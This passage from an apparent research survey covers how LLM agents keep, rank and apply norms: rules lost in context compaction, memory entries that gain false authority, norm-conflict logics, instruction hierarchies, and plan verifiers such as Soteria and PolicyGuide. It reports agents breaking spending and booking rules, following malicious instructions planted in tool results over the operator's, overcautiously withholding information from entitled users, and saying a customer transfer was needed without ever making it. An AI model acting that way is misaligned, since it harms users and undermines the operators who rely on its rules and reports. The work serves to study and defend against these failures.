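The best evidence that losing a rule causes violations comes from summaries that Chen edited. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the whole history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. This separates the effect of the missing rule from the effect of a long session, which the inbox experiment had not done. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheaper model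 to write the summaries could therefore make an agent that usually follows its rules break them more often.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and by 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. The airline's ban on changing basic-economy flights is also company-specific, and nothing in a model's general training would make it reluctant to change someone's flight.

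The 30% is probably high for ordinary use, because Chen kept the summaries very short and always included the forbidden request. Violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit on summary length rose from 15 words to 300. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which harnesses usually leave alone, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. In τ²-bench, the airline policy would be fairly safe because it is part of the fixed instructions, but a customer's request never to fly before 8 a.m. would be at risk.

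### Memories that lose their source

Storage can also give a statement more force than it had. A harness with long-term memory consolidates conversations into short, lasting entries. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call it "authority collapse" when an entry keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. Suppose the airline agent suggests an aisle seat and the customer ignores the suggestion. If the entry reads "customer wants aisle seats", the agent will later treat its own idea as the customer's instruction. A procedure from an outside document can become a standing rule in the same way.

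The researchers made 350 pairs of histories, most of them from τ²-bench conversations. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim came from a tool or the agent and the user never adopted it. They tested seven memory-writing prompts with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the claims that the user had never adopted became memory entries that appeared to have the user's authority. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it stored none of those claims.

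On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The systems stored another 8.2% with their limits intact and left out the rest. They also stored only 61.5% of the claims users had really made, which for a memory of norms is at least as serious as giving authority to unauthorised claims.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents ready-made entries and a task that depended on them. When the entries gave no information about their source, agents acted on 50.3% of unauthorised claims and 49.4% of authorised ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the entry reduced the rate for unauthorised claims only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the entry could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, and using both the label and the source reduced it to 2.7%.

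Those labels were correct by construction. In a complete system, where a model had to work out the source of each entry, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%. This result comes from one combination of models and one simple policy. The policy lets only the user's own words authorise an action, not tool results, so an airline whose agent looks up the current policy with a tool would need an exception.

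### What to store with each norm

Earlier formats omit some of what an agent needs. Neither the CRSEC record nor Criado Pacheco's format has a field for who stated a norm or when. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that whenever the harness compacts a history or changes memory, it should record the source, authority, time and current validity of what it stores. They tested these records as a way to trace faults in agents' runs, not as a way to get agents to obey norms.

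Put together, these proposals and experiments suggest six fields. The example is the customer who dislikes early flights.

| Field | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Never book me a flight before 8 a.m." | Tested: putting the rule back stopped violations |
| Source | The customer, in a chat | Tested: helps a little as plain text |
| Authority | Limits this customer's bookings; can't override airline policy | Tested: simple labels worked well |
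| Scope | New bookings and changes for this customer | Proposed |
| Time | 3 March 2026 | Proposed |
| Expiry | When the customer withdraws it | Tested for facts, not norms |

The agent should store a norm in the user's own words where possible, because a paraphrase can change the norm. For example, if a customer forbids early flights and the agent stores "prefers later flights", the prohibition becomes a preference that the agent can trade against price.

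Scope should have its own field for a similar reason. Without one, an instruction not to delete anything from one inbox could block a routine clean-up of another. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on expiry in which a memory that only accumulated entries did worse than no memory once the facts had reversed, while revoking outdated entries preserved accuracy. Norms may well behave the same way, but none of these studies tested that, or tested all six fields together.

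### Pinning, reinsertion and retrieval

The best-tested way to keep a stored norm in the model's input is pinning, in which the harness holds the norm outside the history and adds its exact words after every compaction. In Chen's trials, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models after ordinary compaction and used about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. Pinning fifteen irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one did no harm.

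Chen's harness started with its rules, while Wang and colleagues' extractor had to find them first. Finding rules is harder, and a norm is more likely to be missed at that step. Pinning also needs a norm that someone can state in a sentence or two, so it works better for a spending limit than for tact towards a bereaved traveller.

Reinsertion means repeating a norm at a chosen moment. In the inbox experiment, a reminder only cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The comparison with pinning is imperfect because the models differed and Chen judged a single action, while the inbox agent could keep working for hundreds of steps as the reminder moved further back in its context. A harness could repeat the norm before every deletion, but the experiment used only one reminder.

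With retrieval, the norm stays in an outside store until a search retrieves it. Du recommends keeping complete records in such a store because rare but important details tend to vanish after several rounds of summarising. These details can be hard to find again because an agent's latest input is often a poor search query. For example, "Get me to Boston on Thursday" has little in common with an instruction about mornings. Salle and colleagues tried a basic version, saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where it was. This didn't raise any model's task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a benchmark of reproducing research papers. The comparison didn't measure whether the agents followed rules.

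None of these experiments compared retrieval with pinning for the same norms. It would be sensible to pin the few short norms that apply throughout and retrieve the many that apply only under certain conditions. The harness could run the search automatically whenever the agent is about to use a booking tool, so that the search wouldn't depend on the model to start it. This proposal has not been tested.

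An agent may also be able to shorten its history without rewriting what people said. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of programming tasks in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising and cost less. In Chen's trials, a compaction method that always kept the oldest turn prevented violations because that turn held the rule. This method would not protect an instruction given later. Yue's request was probably not her first, since it began "Check this inbox too".

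Pinning also preserves norms that should have lapsed. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions, her instruction to wait would no longer have applied. But the extractor only adds entries to its list, so the instruction not to act would still have been there after the next compaction.

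## What should an agent do when norms change or conflict?

An agent that stores every norm it receives will eventually hold norms that contradict one another, because people add exceptions and change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. Later she has children, and says that it must share her health conditions with them. A person would treat the later statements as exceptions to the first, and Olson and colleagues developed rules that let a program do the same.

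### Norm frames and kinds of conflict

Their program stores each statement as a norm frame, which has three parts:

- the context, or the situation in which the norm is active;
- the behaviour, or the acts that the norm covers;
- the evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

A frame's context, behaviour and evaluation correspond to von Wright's condition of application, content and character. In the frame for Karli's second statement, the context is that a person is her husband, the behaviour is the agent telling him about her prescriptions, and the evaluation is "optional". Each frame also has a timestamp.

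Two norms conflict when both are active and their evaluations are incompatible. The kind of conflict depends on how their behaviours are related:

- In a direct conflict, the behaviours are the same: "Do not share my medical records" and "You may share my medical records".
- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. Telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions is one way of sharing her medical records.
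- In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither contains the other. "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" conflict only when sharing the records would upset him.

### Two default assumptions

The program also needs a default for acts that Karli has never mentioned. "Prohibitive closure" forbids any act she hasn't permitted, while "permissive closure" permits any act she hasn't forbidden. Olson and colleagues consider prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as passing on personal information, and permissive closure more reasonable for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. One agent could use both. For example, an airline's agent might search for flights freely but change a booking only with permission.

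In this design, norms restrict what the agent does but never prompt it to act, so the program treats an obligation as a permission. For example, the norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" lets the agent answer the children's questions but would never lead it to contact them.

### Which norm wins

Under the prohibitive default, the agent may do something only if an active permission covers it and no active prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition defeats a permission in two cases:

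1. Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
2. The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers. In this case, the order doesn't matter.

A permission therefore survives a conflict only if it is newer than the prohibition and no broader.

Suppose Karli has made her first two statements and her husband asks about her prescriptions. The permission covers telling him. The prohibition is older, so the first case doesn't apply. The prohibition also covers everything the permission covers, which rules out the second case. The permission stands, so the agent answers. If Karli's mother asks, no permission covers telling her, so the agent refuses.

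Other statements and orders give different results:

| What Karli says | What the agent may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Share my conditions with my children", then "Don't share my records" | Share nothing, even with the children | The ban is newer and broader |
| "Don't share my records", then "You may share my records" | Share the records | The permission is newer and equally broad |
| "You may share my records" and "Don't tell my husband my prescriptions", in either order | Share the records, but not tell her husband her prescriptions | The ban is narrower |
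| "You may share my records" and "Don't upset my husband", in either order | Share the records unless it would upset him | The ban wins where the two overlap |

The rules favour caution. A later broad ban overrides a narrow permission, but a later broad permission doesn't override a narrow ban. This suits private information, though it can restrict more than the speaker intended. If Karli divorces and says "Do not share my medical records", thinking only of her former husband, her children lose access too.

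The rules also compare only behaviours, not contexts. Suppose Karli once said that the agent may share her medical records in an emergency, and the frame stores the emergency as context. If she later says "Do not share my medical records", both statements concern the same behaviour, so the newer ban overrides the earlier permission even in an emergency.

Under the permissive default, a permission overrides a prohibition only if it is newer and no broader. The two defaults resolve conflicts the same way and differ only for acts that no statement covers. Olson and colleagues also proved that the program never infers that an act is both permitted and forbidden in the same context.

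### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues built the rules into SocialBot, a chat agent that uses a symbolic planner. Its plan for answering a question about someone can run only if a check confirms that the person permits the answer.

SocialBot was tested on 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits sharing his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." Both rules cover telling Socrates about juice. The permission is newer, but it isn't narrower, because it covers telling anyone about juice while the ban covers telling Socrates about any drink, so the ban still applies.

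SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. This shows that its parser and planner carry out the rules, at least for simple sentences and one type of action (sharing a preference). It is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because the researchers wrote the answer key themselves.

The result is also weak evidence about language-model agents, since SocialBot doesn't use a language model to understand statements or choose actions. A language-model agent could use the same rules by having the model fill in the frames and ordinary code decide which norm takes priority. But the model could still make mistakes when judging whether one behaviour is a case of another, such as whether naming Karli's pharmacy reveals a prescription, or when setting the evaluation from her wording. When Park and colleagues added "must" to everyday statements, models classified 86% of them as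 obligations on average, compared with 64% for "have to", so two phrasings of the same norm could receive different evaluations.

### Duties that arise from broken duties

An agent that follows Olson and colleagues' rules can always comply by refusing to act. Refusing doesn't help an agent that has already broken a norm. If an airline's agent changes a flight without the customer's "yes", it can no longer ask first, but it now arguably has a duty to tell the customer and offer to reverse the change. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. The standard example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, and Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, present it as four statements:

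1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that he lets them know in advance if he goes.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both, so the four sensible statements produce a contradiction.

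Gupta and colleagues write each duty as a constraint in a logic program, which drops the constraint once the facts show that someone has broken it. Since Jones isn't going, the program drops his duty to go and derives that he shouldn't say he is coming. The same method works for a house that should have no dog, and should have a warning sign if and only if there is a dog. If there is a dog, the program requires a sign. Logicians use this example because its duties all hold at once, so assigning them to different times doesn't resolve it.

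Dropping a broken duty has a drawback, however. The owner presumably still ought not to have a dog, but once the program drops that duty, nothing in it favours finding the dog another home.

### Choosing the lesser violation

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, keep broken norms in force and put a price on them. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) Each norm n has a positive weight v(n), and the cost of a decision d is the total weight of the norms it violates:

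cost(d) = Σ v(n), summed over the norms n that d violates

The agent chooses the decision that violates the lowest total weight of norms, without counting progress towards its goals. Suppose the norm against having a dog has a weight of 3 and the norm requiring dog owners to put up a sign has a weight of 1. Having a dog with a sign gives a total of 3 and having one without a sign gives 4, so an owner who keeps the dog should put up a sign. Having neither violates no norm, so there is still a reason to rehome the dog. For any positive weights, breaking both norms gives a higher total than breaking only the first.

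Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost with no cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
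|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car decides based on the worst case, so it doesn't move right. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better, but the car couldn't have known that. Using the worst case is very cautious, because it gives even a remote possibility of a cyclist as much weight as a likely one.

### Norms that depend on beliefs

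The logic also lets a norm refer to what the agent believes. "Don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist" leaves an uncertain car free to move. "Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" forbids it. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite both of the car's norms in this way:

- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and have ruled out a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

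These norms can never apply at the same time, so they need no ranking. If the uncertain car does not move right, it violates neither norm. The researchers proved that when norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs are accurate, the decision that looks best to the agent is also the best given the facts.

The wording of the airline's rule would matter too. An agent told not to change a flight if it *believes* the ticket is basic economy can comply by never looking up the ticket. If the rule instead forbids a change unless the agent has *ruled out* basic economy, the agent has to look up the ticket before changing the flight.

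Weights are harder to set when many norms interact. Because the weights of violated norms are added together, three violations with a weight of 1 count for more than one with a weight of 2, which may not be what the designer wanted. The designer must also give a specific norm a higher weight for it to take priority over a general one, whereas Olson and colleagues' program compares the behaviours. Engesser and Ciabattoni proved that their problem, for norms that depend on the agent's beliefs, can be translated into one that existing optimisation software handles, but they have not yet built and tested the translation.

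### Instructions from sources of different rank

It makes sense for the agent to give Karli's newer statements more weight than her older ones, because she can revise what she said. When norms come from several sources, the agent also has to consider who has authority. Karli's husband can't revise her instructions, even if he spoke more recently.

The usual approach for language models is an instruction hierarchy. The system message, which carries the operator's instructions, outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. The airline's policy would therefore override a customer's request, and the request would override an instruction hidden in a web page. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 such conflicts:

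| Model | Followed system over user | Followed user over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models mostly kept to the ranking, but models that did well on one kind of conflict didn't always do well on the other. Adding clauses to the system message, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct challenges by users.

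A message from a higher-ranking source usually also comes earlier and has a different label, so a model that seems to respond to rank may be responding to order or label instead. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these factors in *Position, Role or Label?* by giving 14 open-weight models the same instructions in different places. In one trial, instructions from five sources each required a different way of capitalising and joining the words in field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in the tool result instead of the operator's.

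When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Qwen 3 models followed an operator's instruction at the start of the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later instructions, compared with 63% and 76% for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy. Putting the operator's instruction last raised the rate at which Qwen 3 models followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points, but the same preference for recent text would also make them more likely to follow a malicious instruction in a tool result.

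These results look much worse than McCauley and colleagues', partly because the models were different. The instructions also differed, as most of Laddha and colleagues' instructions were single lines that didn't say whether the user could override them. An operator's formatting instruction might reasonably be only a default. An airline can avoid this ambiguity by stating which of its rules customers can't change.

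### More than three ranks

Real agents may have many more sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists subagents, company databases and sensors among them. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled each instruction with a rank, using up to 12 ranks in one task. They told models to follow the higher-ranking instruction in any conflict, or the later one if the ranks were equal. The best of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the 853 tasks.

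This score is lower than the models' success rate on individual conflicts because one mistake fails the whole task. On the coding tasks, which had about six winning style instructions each, GPT-5.4 scored 60.9% with high reasoning effort. If its errors were independent, it followed each of those instructions about 92% of the time. It scored only 15.5% with reasoning turned off, so reasoning evidently helped it handle the conflicts.

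Performance also depended on how the prompt expressed rank. When scores, where the largest wins, replaced rank numbers, where 1 is highest, GPT-5.4's coding result fell by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, although the order of priority hadn't changed. Code that compares two numbers wouldn't have this problem, so it seems safer to let the harness settle any conflict it can detect.

### Several people with different authority

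Most chat formats have a single "user" role, so requests from several people reach the model as names and text within one message. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicts between users. In one example, a chief executive orders work on a new model to stop, but an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog.

Strong models were good at choosing whose instructions to follow. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises accepting invalid requests and rejecting valid ones. Carrying out the instructions was harder when they conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones.

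In another scenario, which resembles Karli's, an agent guards information that only some people may see. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of questions to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An agent that kept Karli's records from her husband in this way would fail to act on the permission she gave.

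A single authority number for each person is also too crude for many settings. Yang and colleagues say that their fixed ranking is a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and that authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. Karli should have the final say over her own records even if the person asking is senior to her at work. An airline customer decides which seat to request but not who qualifies for a refund.

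When users are clearly ranked, an agent can still follow a lower-ranking user's request if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking user's. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a harness that fixes each user's authority outside the model's control and uses a separate model call to plan how to treat each request. In its example, the highest-ranking user wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely", another wants "Best regards", and a third wants at least three bullet points. The planner defers the second request because it is incompatible with the first, but the third can stay because bullet points don't conflict with the first user's wish.

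A person whose request an agent sets aside in favor of another may never find out why. Yang and colleagues argue that users should be able to contest an agent's decision. But when Laddha and colleagues tested models with two conflicting instructions, each model mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 3% of the replies in which it followed one of the instructions.

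## How can norms shape a plan before the agent acts?

Suppose an airline allows cancellations but forbids anyone who cancels to rebook the same route that week. A customer wants to move from Tuesday to Thursday, and the agent decides to cancel the old flight and then book a new one. A program that checks each tool call allows the cancellation, because it breaks no rule, and then blocks the booking. The customer is left without a flight, even though the agent has complied with the policy at every step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent with no way to recover, especially when its earlier actions are hard to reverse.

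Checks on single actions also miss neglected obligations, because they can only block actions the agent tries to take. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro plan everyday tasks for a simulated robot from a first-person picture. In each of 550 scenes, the planner could reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm that the instructions didn't mention. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In the scenes with used dishes, they reached the goal in 64.7% of trials but never washed the dishes.

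The simplest remedy is to put the norm in the planner's input. A broad reminder, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and the specific rule raised it to 63.8%, so more than a third of the plans still broke a rule included in the input. For Gemini 3 Pro, describing the relevant facts in the scene worked nearly as well as giving the rule itself (67.1% against 70.4%). Retrieving five general norms from a database barely helped (24.5%, against 21.6% with no guidance). The model's main difficulty was therefore probably detecting that a norm applied.

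Researchers have also built norms into planning. Much of this work uses symbolic planners, programs that search through actions whose conditions and effects someone has written out in advance. The table shows each method applied to the plan to cancel and rebook.

| Form of the norm | What happens to the plan | Planners tested |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | It can't start unless the rules permit it | Symbolic |
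| Filter | The agent discards it if any step would break a rule | Symbolic and language-model |
| Penalty | It stays available but loses points | Symbolic |
| Preference over results | The agent replaces a step if another has a better result | Symbolic |
| Required workflow step | The agent must find out whether rebooking is allowed before it cancels | Language-model |

### Rejecting a plan that breaks a rule

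Permission can be a precondition of a plan, as in the norm-guided plans that Olson and colleagues gave SocialBot. Soteria applies a stricter test to plans that a language model writes. People first turn the policy into logical formulas, with a model's help. One airline rule requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of a reservation before cancelling it:

∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c, c′.id = c.id and c′.result = true

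In words, every cancellation c must come after a check c′ on the same reservation, and that check must have found no flown flights.

For each task, the model then writes a plan in a small programming language, with a branch for each possible result of a look-up. A proof tool called Dafny checks that every tool call has valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every route through it satisfies the formulas. If the plan omits the check for flights already flown, Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tool, and the model gets a diagnosis and writes another plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also lists a looser kind of plan verification, in which a second language model criticises the plan without formal proof.

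On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four different models, Soteria's agents never broke the formalised rules, while the other methods reached at most 93% compliance. Much of this result is due to a separate monitor, which blocks any call that would break a formula, even if the plan never passed verification. The number of completed tasks is clearer evidence that planning helps. Soteria's agents completed on average 1.7 times as many as the best alternative. After a blocked call, the agent can look in the plan for another permitted route. But the formulas cover only rules that a program can check from the sequence of tool calls, so they couldn't express a norm about tact.

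### Simulating and ranking plans

A norm may come into force only because of something the plan does. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues present ν-BDI, a belief-desire-intention agent that detects such cases by simulating each candidate plan before choosing one. In their example, area 1 of a region floods. The plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires the services to come from areas 2 to 4. Area 2 is safe at the start, but isolating area 1 makes it unsafe. By simulating the plan, the agent finds that the next step, evacuating people to area 2, would violate the first norm.

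The agent scores each plan p as

utility(p) = base(p) + w_f · f − w_v · v

where base(p) is the value of the goals it achieves, f is the number of norms it fulfils, v is the number it violates, and w_f and w_v are weights. With a base of zero and weights of 1, the six possible plans score as follows:

| Evacuate to | Services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
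| 2 | 3 | Broken | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Broken | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Broken | Unfulfilled | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Kept | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Kept | Unfulfilled | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Kept | Unfulfilled | 0 |

The agent evacuates to area 3 and sends the services from area 4. The agent can also use the same simulation to filter plans, discarding any that has a violation or only those with more than a set number of violations.

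The scores would be less helpful if the best plan were unavailable, because the formula gives all violations the same weight. Moving people into an unsafe area gets the same 0 as sending help from slightly too far away. The simulation also assumes every action succeeds, whereas an airline's agent may find the flight it planned to book is now full.

### Hard constraints and penalties

A norm can limit which plans the agent may choose, or it can lower a plan's score. Let U(p) be the value of plan p, V(p) the number of violations in it, and λ the penalty for each:

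Hard constraint: maximise U(p) among plans with V(p) = 0

Penalty: maximise U(p) − λ · V(p)

Suppose plan A is worth 10 and contains one violation, while plan B is worth 7 and contains none.

| Treatment of the norm | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Excluded | 7 | B |
| Penalty of 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Penalty of 4 | 6 | 7 | B |

Here, any penalty above 3 leads to the same choice as the hard constraint. But if plan A were worth 12, the agent would choose it even at a penalty of 4. If plan B became impossible, the agent would still choose plan A, since a score of 6 is better than doing nothing. Under a hard constraint, the agent would have no plan left and would have to refuse or ask someone. A designer who relies on penalties therefore has to know in advance how much the agent could gain by breaking each rule.

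Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give each norm its own penalty, with larger penalties for more serious violations. In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and requires a water supply. If someone detects poison in the water, the agent must stop distributing it for two units of time or incur a penalty of 10. With these values, if stopping the water meant losing the hospital, the agent would keep distributing poisoned water, because the hospital's 25 points outweigh the penalty. An agent using Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic would not do this, because that logic minimises violations without counting goals.

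### Preferring one result to another

A norm can also rank outcomes without putting a number on them. In Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, the agent works through a list of tasks and compares the state that its next action would produce with the states that other available actions would produce. Let a(s) be the result of action a in state s, and let x ≻ y mean that x is better than y according to the norms. The deontic repair rule is:

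If a is the next action and some available action b has b(s) ≻ a(s), the agent does b instead and keeps the rest of the list.

The researchers tested the rule with a symbolic planner that steers a rescue vehicle across a grid. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to fetch before a deadline, and entering a hazard zone violates a norm. Across 1,000 random scenarios, agents with norm constraints never entered a hazard zone. An agent that merely weighed hazards against the value of rescuing people committed the most violations.

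Because the repair rule looks only one step ahead, it wouldn't help the airline customer, whose trouble starts after the cancellation. Another of the agents, called "dutiful", looks further ahead and makes a detour to save someone else only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. When hazard zones didn't slow the vehicle, this agent completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, compared with 50.7% for a similar agent without the look-ahead. It also saved more people on average (1.54 against 1.36). An airline's agent could use the same test and cancel a flight only if it can still book the replacement.

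### PolicyGuide: turning a policy into a workflow

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, give a more formal account of what single-action checks miss. Let P be the set of partial conversations that can still end in compliance with the policy:

P = {τ : for some continuation ρ, the complete conversation τρ complies}

The agent makes its first mistake when it takes a step e from a conversation τ in P to a conversation τe outside P. Nothing it does later can repair the mistake, because P contains every conversation that has a compliant continuation. Even a perfect verifier can therefore guarantee compliance only if it runs before every step that could be a first mistake. Some of these steps are ordinary messages. For example, the telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to verify that a payment went through before telling the customer that it did. A verifier that checks only state-changing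 calls can't stop the agent from sending that message too early.

PolicyGuide first compiles each policy into a workflow graph. GPT 5.4 lists the types of request, writes a procedure for each, and joins the procedures together, with automatic checks along the way. Each node specifies who must act, what they must do and what counts as having done it. Edges lead to the next step, and some nodes branch on a decision. Each state-changing tool the policy permits has an authorisation node, which comes after the steps the policy requires. The airline graph has 158 nodes. Kang and colleagues checked the graphs against the policies by hand but didn't edit them.

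During a conversation, a second model acts as the verifier. It runs after each customer message, before the agent responds:

1. It updates the list of open requests. New requests start at the graph's entry, and continuing ones keep their saved positions.
2. It follows each request through the graph, checking every node against the conversation. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, while the customer's own words are enough for choices and consent.
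3. It stops at the first unfinished node and writes an instruction for that step.
4. Ordinary code saves the position, and the harness adds the instruction to the agent's input.

Suppose a customer asks for a particular flight and the agent goes straight to the booking tool. The verifier sends it back to ask for the user ID, then to look up the customer, and later to search for flights, settle the payment and get a "yes" from the customer. The verifier authorises the booking only after these steps. Because code tracks the agent's position in the graph, the agent doesn't need to remember how far it has got.

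The guidance isn't binding. If the agent attempts an unauthorised state-changing call, the harness removes it and runs the verifier again, but then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message.

### How well PolicyGuide works

Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier and ran each τ²-bench task four times. They compared PolicyGuide with a plain ReAct agent and with *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifier that checks only state-changing calls. The figures are pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four trials.

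| System | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% for the plain agent to 62%, but telecom accounts for about 70% of the gain. By the researchers' count, 27 of the 50 telecom requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 for airline and 1 of 28 for retail. PolicyGuide's small leads over PolicyGuard in airline and retail could be chance. PolicyGuard did better on airline tasks that call for a refusal (100% against 91.7%), and PolicyGuide did better on those that call for a permitted change (34.6% against 19.2%). Checking calls may therefore be enough for a rule like the ban on changing basic-economy flights, while the workflow helps most when steps must follow a set order.

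The researchers also removed parts of the system. For retail and telecom, they used smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's instructions, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy text, no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Neither the graph nor the verifier helped much alone, and the graph alone made the retail agent considerably worse. The extra model calls can't explain the gains, because the verifier without the graph ran on the same schedule. FlowAgent, an existing workflow controller, scored only 35.0% on telecom with the same graph. The airline graph worked for other models without changes, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78%, although PolicyGuard also raised Claude to 78%.

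An agent can reach the correct final state despite skipping required steps, so Kang and colleagues also examined the order of events in 160 telecom runs per system. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome in 142 runs but followed every required step in only 90. The plain agent reached the right outcome in 79 runs and followed every step in 28. Eight of PolicyGuide's 18 failures were neglected duties, in which the agent said the customer needed a transfer to a human colleague but never made the transfer call. The verifier couldn't catch this in time because it runs only when the customer writes. It also added between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each task and made conversations more than five times as long.

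### Should an agent ever plan to break a norm?

Research on normative agents distinguishes systems that prevent violations from those that allow them and respond with sanctions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls these "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement. The usual argument for allowing violations is that emergencies can require them. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an agent that needs to break the speed limit in an emergency, and Meneguzzi and colleagues describe rescue vehicles that break their operating norms to reach a critically ill survivor. Shams and colleagues add that violating one norm may be the only way to comply with a more important one. If every plan violates some norm, regimented enforcement leaves the agent with no plan.

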